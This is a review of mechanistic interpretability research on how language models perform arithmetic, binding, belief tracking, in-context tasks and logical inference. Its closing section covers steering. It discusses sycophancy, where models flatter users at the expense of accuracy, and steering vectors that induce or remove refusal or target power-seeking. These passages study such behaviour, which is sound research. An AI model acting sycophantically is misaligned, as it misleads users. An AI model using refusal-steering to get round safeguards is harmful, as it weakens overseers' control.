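Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" The two inputs differed only in the numbers. The experimenters patched the output of one MLP or one attention block at one token. Let $r'$ be the answer to the question the model is processing, $r$ the answer to the question that supplies the patched activation, and $p$ and $p^*$ the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is

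$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{p^*(r) - p(r)}{p(r)} + \frac{p(r') - p^*(r')}{p^*(r')}\right].$$

Large effects appeared in the first MLP at the number tokens, in attention at the last token in layers 11 to 18, and in the MLPs at the last token around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that attention brings the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs compute the result.

To test this, they chose pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. For these pairs, a component that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but one that carries the result should not. The late MLPs behaved like components that carry the result, while attention behaved like a component that carries the numbers. The table shows the share of the MLPs' effects that comes from the last token in the upper half of the network. This share is based on a sum of separate effects on a logarithmic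 scale, so it doesn't measure their joint effect.

| Model | Different results | Same result |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J, digits** | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| **GPT-J, number words** | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| **Pythia 2.8B** | 43.2% | 5.8% |
| **LLaMA 7B** | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| **Goat (LLaMA trained on arithmetic)** | 33.5% | 7.4% |

The formula may exaggerate this contrast. When $r = r'$, it reduces to $(x-1)^2/(2x)$, where $x = p^*(r)/p(r)$. A patch that makes the answer 10% less likely then scores 0.006, while the same drop contributes 0.056 when the results differ, so weak effects almost disappear in the same-result condition. Still, the highest MLP effects at the last token moved from layers 19 and 20 to layers 14 to 18 when the result stayed the same, which fits the proposed division of work.

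Two other tasks tested whether the late MLPs are specific to calculation. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J had to retrieve a number ("Paul has 3 apples and 5 pens. How many pens does Paul have?") and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact, such as the country of a capital city. These layers therefore matter far more when the model has to calculate than when it only has to output a number.

Stolfo and colleagues also patched each of the 4,096 outputs of the layer 19 MLP separately and compared the 400 with the largest effects on each task. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of these outputs. Arithmetic shared 22% to 23% with number retrieval and 9% to 10% with factual recall, about the 9.8% expected by chance. Layer 19 had the largest effect among the late MLPs on all of these tasks, so comparing individual outputs gives a more specific result than the layer shares alone.

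Training can create the late site. Pythia 2.8B showed almost no such site for questions with three numbers, but after fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 40%, the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) located the transfer to the last token more precisely in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Yan patched the residual stream from one three-digit addition prompt into another and counted a patch as successful only if the model then gave exactly the first prompt's sum. Up to layer 16, patching the last token never succeeded, while patching all the other tokens nearly always did. From layer 17 on, the results reversed. Removing attention in layers 18 and above left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but also removing it in layer 17 reduced accuracy to about zero.

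Yan calls this the point where the model writes the result. However, the patch would also transfer the answer if the last token held only the two numbers and the model added them later. Work on a closely related model suggests this happens.

### Adding months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle on which it represents the months.

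The experimenters used distributed alignment search to find subspaces of the residual stream at the last token that hold the month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the contents of the month or number subspace between prompts produced the predicted answer over 95% of the time. Just after this MLP, the success rate for the month subspace fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the contents of the answer subspace became effective. They found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

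If the model computes the same sum for months and plain numbers, patching activations between the two should work. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February". In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" made it complete an addition with 14, or sometimes 114. Patching in this direction worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as successes. When the model got a month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", its activations still produced the correct sum (30) in 63% of the patches. These errors therefore seem to often arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum to a month.

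Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer 18 MLP, perform most of the addition. Feucht and colleagues selected them because their output vectors lie largely within the subspace for the sum. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. Different clusters of neurons track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and no single neuron represents the whole sum. For a sum of 22, the clusters for 2, 5 and 10 represent 0, 2 and 2. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just these shifts probability towards neighbouring answers. The evidence comes from one model, and how the model converts the sum to a month remains unexplained.

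*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a date task in which the prompt doesn't state the interval. A conference runs from 13 January to 13 March, and the model must work out when a period of the same length ends if it starts on 13 May. It has to infer the two-month interval and then apply it.

The experimenters ran the model on every combination of three months. They averaged the last-token activations to separate the parts that depend on each month alone from the parts that depend jointly on two or all three. They then subtracted one part at a time and checked whether the correct month was still among the three most likely tokens. Without any subtraction, Llama-3.1-8B met this criterion on 85.4% of prompts. Subtracting the joint part for the first two months, which represents the interval, reduced accuracy most in layers 15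 to 17. From layer 18 on, subtracting the part that depends on all three months, which represents the answer, reduced it most.

The model also represented the other two intervals, between the second and third months and between the third and first. Subtracting these parts made almost no difference, so this is another case where activations contain information that the model doesn't use. A joint part taken from prompts about clock times could replace the one for months, so the model seems to represent the interval in a similar form for both. Arora and colleagues found the same progression from interval to answer in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

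### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models can compute intermediate results without writing them out. A training method called CODI teaches a model to replace its written chain of reasoning with a few vectors, or "latent thoughts", which it processes before answering. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) uses CODI to train a three-layer transformer with six latent thoughts. Each step of the task is to multiply the current state by the next input, add 1, and keep the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate state is $3 \times 4 + 1 = 13$. The next step gives $13 \times 5 + 1 = 66$, which leaves a remainder of 16, the answer.

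In one experiment, researchers corrupted one input, restored the residual stream at one position from a correct run, and measured how often the right answer returned. When the second input was corrupted, restoring the residual stream after layer 2 at the marker just before the latent thoughts recovered every answer. Restoring the first latent thought recovered about 80% of answers and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, while restoring later thoughts recovered none. When the third input was corrupted, restoring latent thoughts had no effect, but restoring the answer position after layer 2 recovered every answer. The model therefore computes the intermediate state early in the latent thoughts but takes the last input directly from the prompt.

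A probe could read the intermediate state from all six latent thoughts, including those that recovered nothing when patched. When the experimenters let the answer position attend to only one of the six latent thoughts, any one of the first four was enough to preserve most of the accuracy. The third or fourth can therefore supply the state when it is the only source, but restoring either one fails when the other positions still carry the wrong state.

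With four or more steps, the model no longer represented every intermediate state, and usually only the last one or two were detectable. Liang and Pan explain this by how much information about earlier states the task allows a model to discard. Multiplying by 10 and dividing by 50 leaves only five possible remainders, so most differences between earlier states disappear. With a prime number in place of 50, multiplying by anything except zero keeps all states distinct, so the whole history still affects the result. For prime numbers, accuracy fell and the intermediate states largely disappeared from the activations. These results come from a very small model trained for one task, so larger models that reason in hidden states may behave differently.

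### Logical inference

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters prompts that state whether A and B are true, define C as "not A or not B", and ask whether C is true. The clean and counterfactual inputs differ in one truth value, which reverses the answer. The outcome is the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one.

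Restoring the residual stream one token at a time had the largest effect at the truth value in the early layers, at the end of the definition in the middle layers, and at the end of the question in the late layers. On harder problems, the truth values kept more of their effect in the late layers, possibly because the model had to use them again. The analysis covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions. These made up about 75% of the total for Qwen3 but only 35% to 40% for Llama and Mistral.

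Chen and colleagues also grouped heads by what they attend to and replaced their outputs with averages. In Qwen3-14B, replacing 64 heads that attend back to truth values lowered the outcome by 0.74, while replacing 64 random heads changed it by 0.04. The distinction was weaker in Llama, where replacing eight heads from any of the groups had about as much effect as replacing 64, and in Mistral, where replacing even random heads had a large effect. The order of processing is therefore a more general result than the roles of particular heads.

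In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) examined three decisions a model makes when it writes out its deductions: which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. They changed a relevant fact or rule while keeping the prompt's length the same, and measured the effects of noising and denoising on the logit difference at the decision. Patching about 3% of attention heads at the token just before the decision restored most of the behaviour when denoising and removed most of it when noising.

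The heads that read the facts and rules were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out. Disabling the identified heads greatly reduced accuracy on two established reasoning benchmarks, although the models still wrote in the expected format. It also hurt performance somewhat on general-knowledge questions, so the heads are not used only for deduction. Nguyen and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their results don't show how much of the reasoning takes place in MLPs.

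Restoring the last token's activations doesn't always work. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) uses learned vectors placed before a prompt to change a model's verdict on a syllogism. Restoring all the prompt's activations at a late layer undid 74% to 82% of the change in three models. Restoring only the syllogism's tokens did almost nothing, and restoring only the answer position had a clear effect in just one model, undoing 43% of the change. The change therefore depends on a wider group of positions, but the experiment doesn't identify which ones.

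Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found nearly perpendicular directions for deduction, induction and abduction (inferring the best explanation). In a steering experiment, adding the deduction direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's accuracy on deduction from 48.95% to 55.22%. This shows that the direction can influence reasoning, but not how much of the model's normal reasoning passes through it.

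### Comparison with the recall of facts

Most of these tasks show early effects at the words that differ between the two inputs and late effects at the last token, much like the early and late sites for facts. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because only the words that differ can have an effect before the first layer, and the late effects are expected for the same reason as with facts. The tasks differ in when the information moves, which positions it passes through, and what the model computes along the way.

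Information seems to move in a similar way across several tasks. Middle-layer attention carries numbers to the last token in GPT-J, and information about "who" to the last word in Pythia 1B. In written-out deductions, the same kind of late site appears before each decision as well as before the final answer.

The role of the MLPs depends more on the task. When the model recalls a fact, the important MLPs act at the subject, before attention moves the result to the last token. The MLPs that matter for sums act at the last token, after attention has brought the numbers together. This is probably because a fact about the Space Needle depends on one name, which the model can process at that name's position, whereas a sum depends on two numbers at different positions. The late MLPs contribute little when the model only has to retrieve a number from the prompt, since it doesn't need to combine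 numbers.

The size of the group also varies. Feucht and colleagues traced most of an addition step to 28 neurons in one layer, while the heads that read premises are spread out. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues that even the retrieval step in factual recall is redundant and scattered, so the compact group for addition may be unusual.

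## Results on information and tasks given in the prompt

If a prompt says Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model can't get Bob's country from its weights, so its activations have to link each person to the right country. Researchers call this binding, and patching can show what the link consists of.

### Two people and two countries

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model, prompts such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand". They then asked which city Alice or Bob lives in.

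Their first experiment takes activations from a second prompt. Suppose, with invented names, that this prompt places Carol in Italy and Dave in Japan. They replace the residual stream at "France" with the one at "Italy" in every layer, and hold the later words of the description fixed so that the patch can only affect how the model answers the question.

Replacing the activations at "France" with those from "Italy" makes the model place Alice in Rome, while it still places Bob in Bangkok. If the activations at "France" recorded that Alice lives there, the ones from "Italy" would point to Carol, and the model would have no country for Alice. Similarly, when Carol's activations replace Alice's, the model answers "Paris" for Carol. The link between person and country must therefore depend on something that "France" and "Italy" share, such as being the first country in the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt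 propose that the model attaches one tag, or binding ID, to the first person and the first country, and a different tag to the second pair.

The tag isn't simply the word's position in the text. LLaMA models add position information inside each attention computation, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without changing its content. Swapping the apparent positions of the two people, or of the two countries, barely changed the answers.

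The experimenters then swapped the tags themselves. They subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second. The particular countries average out, so this leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the tags without changing the countries. The table gives the share of answers that agree with the original text, corrected for the model's bias towards later items.

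| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| **Countries** | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| **People** | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Both** | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone reverses the answers, but making both leaves them almost unchanged. For the first person, the separate effects are both 0.99 and the joint effect is 0.02, which gives a cross-interaction of −1.96. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

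The tags also work across tasks. In prompts with three people, the experimenters replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with tags from prompts about favourite foods and 0.71 with tags from prompts about coloured shapes, compared with 0.88 with tags from the original task and 0.31 with random vectors. But in a multiple-choice task, a different model with 13 billion parameters seemed to bind each letter directly to the text of its option, without an abstract tag.

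### Longer lists

A tag for "first" or "second" is enough to tell two pairs apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and designed a counterfactual input that separates three possible mechanisms. In a short version, the clean input pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. The counterfactual input pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

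The experimenters patch the last token's residual stream from the counterfactual run into the clean run, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the patched activation carries:

| What the activation carries | Answer after patching |
|---|---|
| **The place in the list (second)** | jam |
| **The name in the question (Ann)** | ale |
| **A pointer to the answer (pie)** | pie |
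| **None of these** | tea |

In lists of 20 groups, a group's place in the list determined the answer for groups near the beginning and the end. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were items from nearby groups. The model compensated for this imprecision with the other two mechanisms, and word order affected which one it relied on more. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, because information flows only from left to right. For questions that ask who loves tea, the model therefore relied more on a pointer to the answer.

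A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself, so the experimenters also used a counterfactual answer, "cod", that didn't appear in the clean input. Patching at the same layer no longer produced the counterfactual answer, as expected if the patched activations held a pointer, because the clean input contained no "cod" to point to. Patching one layer later did produce "cod".

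Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula for the probability of each item. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual distributions are identical, the formula scored 0.95 for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. A formula that used only an item's place in the list scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all items as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, so results from prompts with two or three pairs give an incomplete account of binding.

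### Boxes and fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines whether further training changes how a model retrieves information given in the prompt. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, in statements such as "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete. The task is usually called entity tracking, although nothing moves between boxes in this version.

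They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA 7B. They then tested the same heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing all other heads' outputs with averages and keeping every MLP.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA 7B** | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **Vicuna 7B** | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
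| **Goat 7B** | arithmetic, with few trainable weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| **FLoat 7B** | arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored 0.01 or less. Training on arithmetic made the models much better at this unrelated task, and the original heads account for most of their accuracy. When the experimenters searched the two arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original heads.

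Prakash and colleagues used three contrasts to test what information the heads carry. Suppose the clean input lists a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, and asks about X. For the position contrast, the counterfactual input lists other objects in boxes A, B and C and asks about C, the third box. Patching heads that carry the position of the correct box should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the clean list. The other two contrasts test for the box's label and for the object itself. For each contrast, the researchers trained a mask to choose which heads to patch together. They found that two groups of heads carry mainly the position, and that a final group uses it to fetch the object. The groups had the same roles in all four models.

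To find out what fine-tuning had improved, they ran LLaMA and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and patched activations from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA. This tests the effect of the training rather than the input. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching those that pass on the position also helped a lot. The evidence comes from one task and three models fine-tuned from the same base model, so it doesn't establish that fine-tuning generally preserves mechanisms.

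### What a character believes

A similar use of order appears when the question is about a character's beliefs. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The model has to report what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character didn't see it being filled. The main results are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 80 pairs of stories per experiment.

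In one experiment, the clean story asks about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and uses new drinks, so that Carla fills her cup first, with tea. Patching the last token's residual stream after layer 56 changes the answer to "tea", because by then the activation contains the drink. Patching it between layers 34 and 52 gives "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers the activation indicates only that the answer is the first drink, which is beer in the clean story. This result would be hard to explain if the patch had merely copied an answer or damaged the model.

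Other patches showed the earlier steps. Information about the order of the characters and containers is at their own tokens in layers 20 to 34 and reaches the tokens of the drinks in layers 33 to 38. The model then uses this information to find the right drink.

Some stories also specify whether one character can observe the other. Here the experimenters patched activations from a story in which the character can see the other's actions into one in which they can't, and checked whether "unknown" changed to the name of a drink:

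| Tokens patched | Layers in which the patch works |
|---|---|
| **The sentence about who can observe whom** | 10 to 23 |
| **The question and answer** | after 31 |
| **Both** | all after 10 |

Between layers 24 and 31, patching either group of tokens alone has little effect, but patching both changes the answer. Prakash and colleagues suggest that each group holds a copy of the same tag and that the model has to match the copies, so patching only one creates a mismatch. A search over single groups of tokens would have missed this step.

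With two characters and two containers, order is always enough to identify the answer, so the experiments can't show how the model would handle more characters. They also include only stories that the model answered correctly, and most of the smaller models tested couldn't do the task reliably.

### Tasks shown by examples

A prompt can also define a task through examples. After "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a capable model continues with "dirty". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the heads that carry the task from the examples to the last token. Its counterfactual input shuffles the examples' answers, so the prompt no longer pairs each word with its correct answer.

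For each head $h$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over ordinary prompts, which gives $\bar h^t$. They then inserted this average into runs on shuffled prompts $\tilde x$ and measured the change in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$p\big(y \mid \tilde x,\; h \leftarrow \bar h^t\big) - p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

This is a denoising effect, except that the inserted value is an average over many prompts. Averaging the effect over all tasks and prompts gives each head's average indirect effect. In GPT-J, the experimenters took the ten heads with the highest average indirect effects and summed their average outputs for a task to get the task's function vector.

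They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a new prompt. The table gives accuracy on six tasks, for questions the model can answer when it sees ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-J, shuffled examples** | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| **GPT-J, no examples** | 5.5% | 57.5% |
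| **Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples** | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| **Llama 2 70B, no examples** | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The transfer to prompts without examples shows that these heads' combined output is enough to make the model perform the task, whereas localisation alone would show only that the heads matter when the prompt contains examples. The vector is an average over prompts about other words, so it can't contain the answer, and the model still has to compute the opposite of the new word. Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that the vector has little effect when they add it in late layers, where little computation remains.

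The vector also does more than favour certain words. A substitute that matched the antonym vector's 100 most favoured tokens was only 4.8% accurate, compared with 48.2% for the original. Some vectors can be combined. One combination adds the vector for copying the last item of a list to the vector for naming the first country's capital, then subtracts the vector for copying the first item. It made GPT-J name the last country's capital in 60% of cases, compared with 32% with ten examples. The same arithmetic achieved only 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with examples.

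A function vector for antonyms may not represent the abstract idea of an antonym. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this kind of abstraction with seven concepts and four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same concept. The researchers also ranked heads by how consistently their outputs reflected the concept across formats and languages. In Llama 3.1 70B, only one of the top 50 heads on this measure was also in the top 50 by average indirect effect.

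Opiełka and colleagues add up the outputs of the consistent heads and call the sum a concept vector. They compared the two kinds of vector on an ambiguous prompt ending in "salty", which the model would normally translate into French. The table shows the largest increase in any token's probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| **English examples** | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
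| **French examples** | the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| **Multiple-choice examples** | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encodes the format of the prompts it was extracted from as well as the task. The concept vector is more stable across formats, but most of the heads it comes from have little measured effect when patched.

Selecting heads by indirect effect also requires searching over patches. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a selection method that needs no counterfactual prompts and only one run per prompt. The selected heads were fairly stable, with seven to ten of the ten recurring across different samples of prompts.

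### Choosing an option and finding its letter

Multiple-choice questions require a further kind of binding, because the model has to output a letter. Suppose the right option is "(A) white" and the next is "(B) grey". The two contrasts that Wong and colleagues used both make B the right answer:

| Counterfactual input | First option | Second option | What changes about the right option |
|---|---|---|---|
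| **Letters moved** | (B) white | (A) grey | its letter |
| **Contents moved** | (A) grey | (B) white | its letter and its place |

An activation that encodes only the correct option's position should change only when the contents move, while one that encodes its letter should change in both cases.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe to identify the correct option on ordinary multiple-choice science questions, where each position always has the same letter, and then shuffled the letters. At the line break after the last option, the probe still identified the correct option's position in the middle layers, but not its letter. Just before the answer, in the late layers, it identified the letter but not the position. The model therefore seems to choose an option before it determines the option's letter.

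Patching supports the second stage more clearly than the first. Replacing only the part of the activation that the probe reads had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the opening bracket just before the answer. The model may not use the early information about the winner at that line break, or it may have other copies.

Patches after the individual options provide some causal evidence for the first stage. A second probe reads a single coordinate that indicates whether an option is correct. Copying the clean values of this coordinate to the options with the same letters recovered 87% of the lost logit in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct when the letters were moved and 75% when the contents were moved. In Qwen3-8B, it recovered 45% and 38%. Matching the options by content instead recovered almost nothing, and in one case made the result worse.

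A plain score for correctness would also produce this result, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the coordinate is tied to the letter. "White" is correct in both prompts, so giving it its own clean score changes little, while giving that score to "grey" makes the model choose "grey".

The stages may also overlap. When the letters were moved, replacing the whole activation after each option with the one after the option with the same content recovered 102% of the lost logit in Llama and 76% in Qwen. The activation after "white" therefore seems to already include its letter, much like the direct binding that Feng and Steinhardt found. Both models are small, and all the prompts followed one template.

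### A supplied passage and stored knowledge

Sometimes the prompt and the weights provide competing answers. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied this conflict in ATLAS, a language model trained together with a search system that supplies relevant passages. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage, so the stored answer was always available. Their outcome was

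$$Y = \log \frac{p(\text{false answer})}{p(\text{true answer})}.$$

The first contrast replaces the true answer in the passage with a false one, such as "Stockholm" with "Milan" in a passage about the capital of Sweden. If the model relied only on stored knowledge, the replacement would change nothing, so the total effect measures how much the model copies from the passage. ATLAS copied in most cases. Inserting activations from the run with the false answer into the run with the true one showed that almost all of the effect came from the tokens of the answer itself.

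The second contrast tests what makes the model copy. Both runs use a passage with the false answer, but one adds noise to the subject ("Sweden") or to the words expressing the relation ("the capital of"). The subject and the relation had total effects of similar size. Their tokens mattered in the early layers, and the answer tokens mattered in later ones. Farahani and Johansson infer that the model first assesses whether the passage is relevant and then extracts the answer.

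ATLAS's assessment of whether a passage is relevant to the question can be crude. Asked for the capital of Sweden, it answered "Stockholm" when the passage said that Milan was the capital of Italy. When the passage said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden, it answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98.

The experiments restored MLP and attention outputs six layers at a time, and the second contrast relies on noise, so the exact layers are uncertain. ATLAS also learned to use passages during training, and a general-purpose model given a passage in its prompt may rely on it more or less. Neither contrast changes the question, so the experiments show when the passage overrides stored knowledge but not where the model recalls the stored answer.

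## Results on refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours in long answers

Mediation analysis is harder when the behaviour is a property of a whole answer. A sum has one right answer, whose logit is easy to measure, but a chatbot can refuse a request in thousands of ways. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy, can be just as varied. There is also often no minimally different prompt for comparison. A harmful request and a harmless one usually differ in subject, vocabulary and length, so most of their tokens have no counterpart. Long answers add a further problem, because if a patch changes one generated token, the model reads the new token at every later step, and the patched and unpatched runs soon contain different sentences.

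### Measuring a whole answer

One workaround is to fix two contrasting answers in advance and measure how probable the model makes each of them. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, do this for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Let $q$ be a question, $c$ an instruction to be sycophantic or not, $s$ a stored sycophantic answer and $n$ a stored normal one. Their outcome is

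$$M(c) = \operatorname{mean}_t \log p(s_t \mid c, q, s_{<t}) - \operatorname{mean}_t \log p(n_t \mid c, q, n_{<t}).$$

Averaging over tokens keeps an answer's length from dominating $M$. Both instructions are tested on the same text, so the positions in the answer line up. But the model might never write either answer, so $M$ measures its preference between two given texts, not what it would write by itself.

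Another workaround is to compare predictions on a shared prefix. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use it to study steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model generates. They generate the steered answer once, then feed the prompt and that answer to the model with and without the vector. At each position where the top tokens of the two runs differ, they compute the logit difference between those tokens, then average over these positions. They skip positions where the top token is the same because many words in an answer follow almost automatically from the words before them, and the average is meant to measure the effect of steering where it changes the prediction.

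The most direct method is to let the model write freely and have another model judge the result. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as a success only if it gets the top score for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency. Its judges agreed with a human evaluator in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on the task. However, each verdict requires generating a complete answer, and attribution patching can't use verdicts because they have no gradient. These studies therefore use stored or shared text to search for components and a judge to check the result.

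### Choosing which heads to steer

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use stored answers to decide which attention heads to steer. Their method, generative causal mediation, extends contrastive causal mediation, which they presented in 2025. They start with prompts that lead to contrasting long answers, such as one in prose and one in verse. They then estimate how much each head shifts the model's preference from one answer to the other, and steer only the heads with the largest effects.

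The tests used three chat models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters, ten steering strengths and twelve different head counts. The success rates in the table are averages over all these settings and models. The steering vector here is the difference between the average activations for the two behaviours.

| How the heads were chosen | Inducing refusal | Reducing sycophancy | Prose to verse |
|---|---|---|---|
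| **Activation patching** | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| **Attribution patching** | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| **Attention knockouts** | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| **Probes** | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| **At random** | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

The averages are low partly because they include settings that are far too weak or too strong. With good settings, steering at most 5% of the heads worked at least 80% of the time in every case but one. Attribution patching did as well as exact patching, so its errors matter little for this purpose.

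The results for sycophancy show why successful steering is weak evidence of localisation. In the Qwen model, steering a random 3% of heads could remove sycophancy from every test answer. On prompts from other datasets, steering the best heads reduced sycophancy only 10% to 30% of the time, compared with 40% to 80% for refusal. For some models and tasks, steering all heads worked as well as steering a chosen few.

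Using probes to choose which heads to steer can make a model less accurate. In *COMPASS* (2026), steering the heads whose activations best distinguished right from wrong answers lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on one mathematics benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6%. Choosing heads by their effect on next-token logits consistently raised accuracy in three models. In *ChainSearch* (2026), which uses a synthetic reasoning task, steering heads that separated the two classes well worked no better than steering random ones.

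The same question arises within a single steering vector, which may have thousands of entries. In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026) train the vector together with a mask that sets many of its entries to zero. On power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination, the masked vectors scored 97% to 99% as high as full ones. However, the trained masks set fewer entries to zero than intended. For power-seeking, they zeroed 66% to 68% of entries whether the target was 70%, 80% or 90%.

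Doan and colleagues also report that 26.7% of the dimensions capture 94.3% of the steering effect, but they measure that effect as changes in activations one layer later, not changes in behaviour. A vector added to certain dimensions of the residual stream will mostly show up in those same dimensions at the next layer, so the high share is unsurprising and doesn't show that these dimensions mediate power-seeking.

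### Circuits that carry refusal steering

In many chat models, the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along a direction that influences whether the model refuses. Cheng and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the connections that carry the effect of steering along this direction. About 10% of the connections from the steered layer onward were enough for 85% faithfulness in Gemma 2 2B, and the shares were 11% in a Llama model and 8% in a Qwen model. The remaining connections had a faithfulness close to zero.

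They then repeated the search in two of the models with vectors from two other training methods. The three vectors pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42), but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections. A circuit found with one vector also carried the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 10%. Different vectors therefore seem to act through much the same later components when they are applied at the same layer.

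Steering mostly changed what the attention heads copy, not where they attend. Holding all attention weights at their unsteered values weakened steering by only 8.8% on average, while holding the copied content at its unsteered values weakened it by 64%. Subtracting the vector from the MLP inputs weakened it by 45%. These reductions overlap, so they can't be treated as separate parts of the total effect.

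The refusal signal also seems redundant. Deleting a random 40% of the vector's entries left most of its effect intact. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* reports that steering 28% to 48% of the components before the direction's layer retained 88% to 101% of the full effect in four models. This share of components is much larger than 10%, but the 10% figure counts connections in later layers.

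### Restoring one coordinate

None of this establishes that a model uses the same circuit without steering. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu address this by dividing the computation at the layer where the direction was measured. A "reconstruction circuit" before that layer determines the activation's coordinate along the direction, and a "transmission circuit" after it carries changes in that coordinate to the output.

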